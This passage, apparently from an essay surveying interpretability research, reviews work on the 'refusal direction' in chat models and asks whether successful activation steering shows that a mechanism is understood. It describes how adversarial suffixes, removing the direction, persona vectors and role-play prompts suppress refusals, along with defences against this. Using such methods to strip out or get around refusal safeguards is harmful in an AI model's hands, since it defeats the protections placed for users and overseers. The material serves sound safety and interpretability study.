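Arditi and colleagues also studied how adversarial text gets around refusal. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B normally refuses and measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along the refusal direction. The value was high for the requests alone and with random text appended, but an adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

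In Vicuna, by contrast, Zou and colleagues' harmfulness reading stayed accurate on prompts with adversarial text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two teams got different results because they measured different things. This is a better explanation than coincidence, though coincidence is possible because the results come from different models and Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix.

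Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other accepted requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to other refused ones. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming refusal at the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had looked.

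Taking a difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they can't be distinguished by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

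A "No" here could be a judgment that the cake is harmless or just a word typical of refusals. Zhao and colleagues' slides include a clearer example, with a harmful request. The model first answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed that to "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. A direction that represented harm should have had the opposite effect, so the refusal direction seems to promote the words of a refusal, whatever they mean in context.

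A commenter on the team's post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a true refusal would decline to answer the question. The team replied that the direction may work more shallowly than its name suggests, by directly producing the tokens that models learn to use when they refuse. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering gives mixed results, and the model sometimes declines to answer. On this account, the danger attributed to yoga in Gemma's output was probably a reason generated to fit a refusal already under way, although Zhao and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models, not Gemma.

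The separation also explains how adversarial prompts can work. Some of the prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness reading high. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on that reading. The reading can therefore be used to detect harmful requests. In Qwen2, it recognised 75% of those that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the two directions, to make them more robust to adversarial prompts.

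### What else refusal depends on

Mediation means a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is a harmful request, the outcome is a refusal, and the intermediate variable is how far the activations lie along the refusal direction. If the whole effect went through that variable, setting it would determine whether the model refuses, regardless of anything else in the prompt or the activations.

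Arditi and colleagues' data include an exception, Llama-2 7B, in which something other than the direction can evidently sustain refusal. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, they tested models with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B still avoided a harmful answer 77% of the time with its default system prompt, compared with 20% without it. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Llama-2's prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its content doesn't fully account for the gap.

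Refusal also depends on the character a model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of two models. On 313 harmful requests, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, 56% of Llama's answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the drop in refusals was not all compliance. The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would give −1.

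To find out where the persona has its effect, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at different layers of Llama. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector was applied, left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%. They infer that the model still computes a refusal signal but the persona keeps later layers from expressing it.

In their main result, removing the persona direction at layer 20 restores refusals to 96.8%. This is weak evidence, because it undoes the steering at the layer where they applied it. Removing the direction at layer 22 is a better test. That brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The steering must therefore act mostly through layers after layer 22. But these experiments use an artificial vector, so they don't show how much a model's ordinary persona affects its refusals.

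Role-play prompts, which ask a model to answer as a character, provide evidence without an artificial persona vector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that these prompts add a persona component distinct from refusal. When the refusal direction was strengthened, 38.0% of role-play attacks still succeeded, and suppressing the persona component as well reduced this to 17.5%. This explanation applies to non-transformer language models, but in the transformers tested, the persona component pointed in the same direction as refusal.

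Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, add another complication. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
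|---|---|---|
| No | original | 0% |
| Yes | original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | none | 70% |
| Yes | rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | taken from the steered run | 48% |

The model usually refused despite the steering when its original reasoning was kept, so the written text can support a refusal even when the activations no longer do. When steering could also change the reasoning, the direction was about as effective as in ordinary chat models. The direction therefore still controls refusal in this model, and much of its effect passes through the text the model writes. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and have not tested which parts of the reasoning matter.

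### What remains of the claim

These results don't overturn Arditi and colleagues' basic finding that, in many chat models, one direction is enough to switch refusal of harmful requests on or off under ordinary conditions. They do limit what the finding means, because other directions can do the same, this one doesn't seem to represent harm, and a system prompt, a persona or a chain of thought can alter its effect.

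Developers can train models to depend less on the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, and Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models to keep refusing when the direction is removed. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), models trained for this still refused more than 90% of the time without it. The direction's power over refusal therefore depends partly on how developers train their models, and refusal can involve more than the direction that controls it.

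## Does successful steering show that the mechanism is understood?

Researchers can switch refusal on and off with a direction without knowing how the model computes that direction or what later layers do with it. Some treat this success as evidence that they have found part of the mechanism, the internal process that normally produces refusal. The main objection is that steering with the direction might change the output while bypassing that process.

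### The argument from successful prediction

Arditi and colleagues previewed their refusal paper in a 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. It contains the argument in a simple form:

1. Suppose that many different harmful requests all produce one internal feature, and that this feature makes the model refuse.
2. Erasing the feature should then prevent refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.
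3. Both of these happen.
4. So the feature is part of how the model refuses.

The post adds that using the direction to disable refusal "validates our interpretability results". The argument isn't a proof, because something else could produce the same two effects. Its strength depends on how surprising the effects would be if the hypothesis were false. They are more surprising because, in the experiments for the post, the team chose the direction only for how well removing it stopped refusal, and then found that adding it caused refusal.

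Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, makes a similar case in a later comment on the post. He calls the result one of his favourite short examples showing that interpretability is real, because it is "hard to fake" but straightforward to achieve with interpretability techniques. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it would be an odd coincidence if subtracting two averages gave a direction that controls refusal but has nothing to do with how the model refuses.

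However, the post does not claim to explain the mechanism fully. The team did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text or how it turns the direction into the text of a refusal, and these two steps make up most of the mechanism.

### The abandoned refusal circuit

The project began as a search for the refusal circuit. The team used activation patching and related methods. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which components change the output. The team found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it, so they moved up a level, from components to features. Nanda describes the single-direction result as a "fallback idea".

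The post suggests that the attempt may have failed because there is no separate refusal circuit to find. The team believed that refusal develops only during fine-tuning, which seems mostly to refine circuits a model already has, or to nudge its activations towards particular regions, rather than to build new circuits. But one team's difficulty with the methods of 2024 is weak evidence that no separate circuit exists.

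Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that explaining models through circuits is the wrong goal. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares language models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the detail, including the edge cases where risks often arise. They also point to the poor record of circuit research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead.

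An explanation can reasonably use a high-level variable, such as a direction, instead of a circuit, but successful steering doesn't by itself show that the mechanism is understood. Meteorologists trust air pressure because it helps them predict weather they haven't yet seen. A direction would likewise have to help predict model behavior that researchers haven't yet seen. It may also miss edge cases, as a circuit can, because it is an even shorter summary of the model.

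### Control handles and causal variables

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control handle from an internal causal variable. A control handle is anything a researcher can use to change a model's behaviour, while an internal causal variable is a quantity the model itself uses to produce it. The paper uses refusal as an example to set out which claims each kind of evidence supports.

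| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new adversarial prompts |
| For one prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change works on this prompt | The change works on other prompts |

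Steering belongs in the middle row. A vector that steers well may mix several concepts, may be one of many with the same effect, or may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Before concluding that a vector corresponds to a causal variable, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that steering with it works across different kinds of data, affects only the intended concept, and ideally combines with the model's other computations as the hypothesis predicts. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

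Joshi and colleagues argue that success on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, and that knowing why a method works helps predict when it will stop working. They offer this as a response to the pragmatic view that a vector that works is good enough.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector to favour correct answers and added it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to have amplified existing preferences. Testing it only on questions that the model usually gets right would have made it look like a representation of correctness. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also found that steering along such directions corrected some answers and made others wrong, with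 no consistent gain.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers exactly as intended may not point along the variable that the model uses. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry activation. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) raises that entry by 2, so both vectors produce the same output. Yet their cosine similarity is only 4 / (2 × √29), or about 0.37. A researcher who tried to interpret the direction of (2, 5) would mostly be interpreting an entry that has no effect on the output.

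Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the model's output scores. If the output ignores some vector *v*₀, then *Jv*₀ = 0, and for any steering vector *v*:

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

Any multiple of *v*₀ would work equally well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and testing the output cannot distinguish them. The proof covers only changes small enough for *J* to be a good approximation. *J* also varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output on one prompt may change it on another.

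The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to them. Automatic classifiers found that this made little difference to the traits, about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average in the two models tested. In the Qwen model, however, the random vector changed the output scores about as much as steering itself did. In a separate test, the difference in traits reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The results suggest that different vectors can produce similar amounts of a trait, but not that they have the same effect on the model.

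They also compared vectors computed by two different methods. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The cones of refusal directions are better evidence that directions aren't unique, because those directions had to work both when added and when removed.

Removing a direction can distinguish between vectors that have the same effect when added. In the toy model, removing the direction of (2, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), while removing the direction of (2, 5) leaves about (1.2, −0.5). The first entry determines the output, so the two removals have different effects. It is therefore worth testing both addition and removal, as Arditi and colleagues did. But every direction in a refusal cone can pass both tests, so passing them still doesn't identify a single variable.

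### Concepts that don't steer and gains that don't last

Steering along a direction can fail to control a model's behaviour even when the direction reliably separates two kinds of prompt. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the tendency of human gamblers to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 separated open from settled outcomes, even in prompts not used to compute it. The researchers then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and the average wager rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or "open".

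The experiment tested one layer of one model and added the vector only at the last token, so the model may use this information elsewhere. The result still slightly supports the argument from successful prediction, because if a readable direction can fail to steer, then a direction that does steer has passed a test it could have failed.

Steering can also succeed for a trivial reason. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two reasoning tests, and its score rose from 0 to 100% on both. Before steering, the model had almost never given its answer in the required format. The vector made it use that format, and Yuan and Vlachos conclude that its reasoning had not improved. One test was evenly split between two possible answers, so repeating one answer would have scored only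 50%. If only the format changed, the model must already have been able to work out the answers.

Their main experiment used a small Llama model that could not recognise contradictions. Given "Alice is married to Bob", it accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows. Steering raised its accuracy on contradictions to 100%, but it also made the model call most statements that did follow contradictions, so its accuracy on those fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. On three other tests, simply raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering.

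The timing of the steering is the clearest evidence that the vector changed the model's choice of word. Applying the vector only as the model wrote its final label produced the whole gain, and applying it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. The drop to 40.4% is harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength avoids such damage, but their table lists perfect accuracy at three lower strengths, so they may have steered too hard.

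The refusal direction may work in a similar way, since Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it directly promotes the wording of a refusal.

### Whether the model computes from the edited value

If a direction is a causal variable, later steps should use its edited value as they would use one the model computed itself. To test this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one state and left the written text unchanged.

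Suppose the state is 0 and the next move flips it, so the correct next state is 1. If the edit changes the internal state to 1 and the model computes from that value, it will write 0. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after edits of the same dimension in random parts of the activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just supplied a fixed answer. These results are good evidence that the model was using the edited variable.

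They found nothing comparable for ordinary steering, which they tested with function vectors. These are made by averaging the output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained scrambled examples of the task, so the model needed an intervention to do it. As a reference, the researchers replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from a correct prompt.

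| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen (% of reference effect) | Llama (% of reference effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the one from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they did not work by recreating the activation the model normally has at that layer when it does the task. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked better than the vector for the task being tested.

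These results cover only the last token and one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it. They may not apply to refusal. In their post, Arditi and colleagues set the value along the refusal direction to its average on harmful requests, so they did not push it far beyond its natural range, although they set it at every token.

### Tracing a steering vector through the model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the circuit that carries the effect of a refusal vector. They treated each of three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, as a network of components joined by connections. For each prompt, they compared a steered run with an unsteered one and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the model's next word. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their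 unsteered values.

They measured how much of the effect survived by comparing the scores of the steered and unsteered words:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(no steering)) / (*m*(full steering) − *m*(no steering))

Here *m* is the steered word's score minus the unsteered word's score. If steering raises *m* from −4 to 6 and the circuit alone raises it to 4.5, faithfulness is 8.5 / 10, or 85%. The circuit needed about 10% of the connections after the steering layer to reach that level (900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B). The remaining connections recovered almost none of the effect.

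In each of two models, Cheng and colleagues then compared three refusal vectors, one from a difference in means and two from different kinds of training. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10%. This helps with the problem of non-uniqueness because the different vectors act through largely the same connections, much as (2, 0) and (2, 5) both act through the first entry.

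The team also tested which parts of attention the effect of steering depends on. Holding the attention weights, which determine the positions each head reads from, at their unsteered values reduced the effect by 8.83% on average. Holding the information that the heads copy at its unsteered values reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing this information. Cancelling the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward networks reduced the effect of steering by about 45%, so they matter as well.

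For each head, the team could also calculate what the vector adds to the copied information and which words this addition promotes. In one Gemma head, it promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a trained vector that made no sense when the team examined it directly. Across heads, the words related to both harm and refusal.

This is the most detailed account so far of how a refusal vector changes the output, and it suggests that the researchers who found the refusal direction gave up on circuit analysis too early. It covers one concept and one steering layer per model, and explains little of what the feed-forward networks do. It also begins at the steering layer, so it can't explain how a model gets from a harmful request to the refusal direction. Most importantly, it traces only steered runs, and a model might use other connections when it refuses without steering.

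### Tests that would strengthen the inference

Several further tests could help distinguish a causal variable from a direction that is merely useful for controlling the model. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing any intervention with random ones of the same size, which for steering means adding random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors work as well, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the direction. Comparison with vectors for other concepts is a stricter test, which the Qwen function vector failed.

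Researchers can also limit the intervention to the size of naturally occurring changes in the activations. A vector that works only at many times that size may be forcing the output. A related test swaps activations between two inputs, so the activations come from the model itself. But a swap at one layer can fail because the model stores the same information elsewhere, so failure alone doesn't rule a variable out.

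Testing a vector on new inputs is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Yuan and Vlachos tried their vector on questions that the model already answered correctly, and Yu and colleagues tried theirs on cases where the model preferred a wrong answer. Both vectors had already passed an easier test. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking that an effect persists under paraphrasing and that unrelated behaviour doesn't change.

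The most direct test for refusal would be to trace the connections a model uses when it refuses a harmful request without steering, and compare them with those Cheng and colleagues found. If the two sets largely matched, and disabling these connections stopped ordinary refusals but left other behaviour intact, that would be good reason to think the refusal vector acts through the model's own mechanism.
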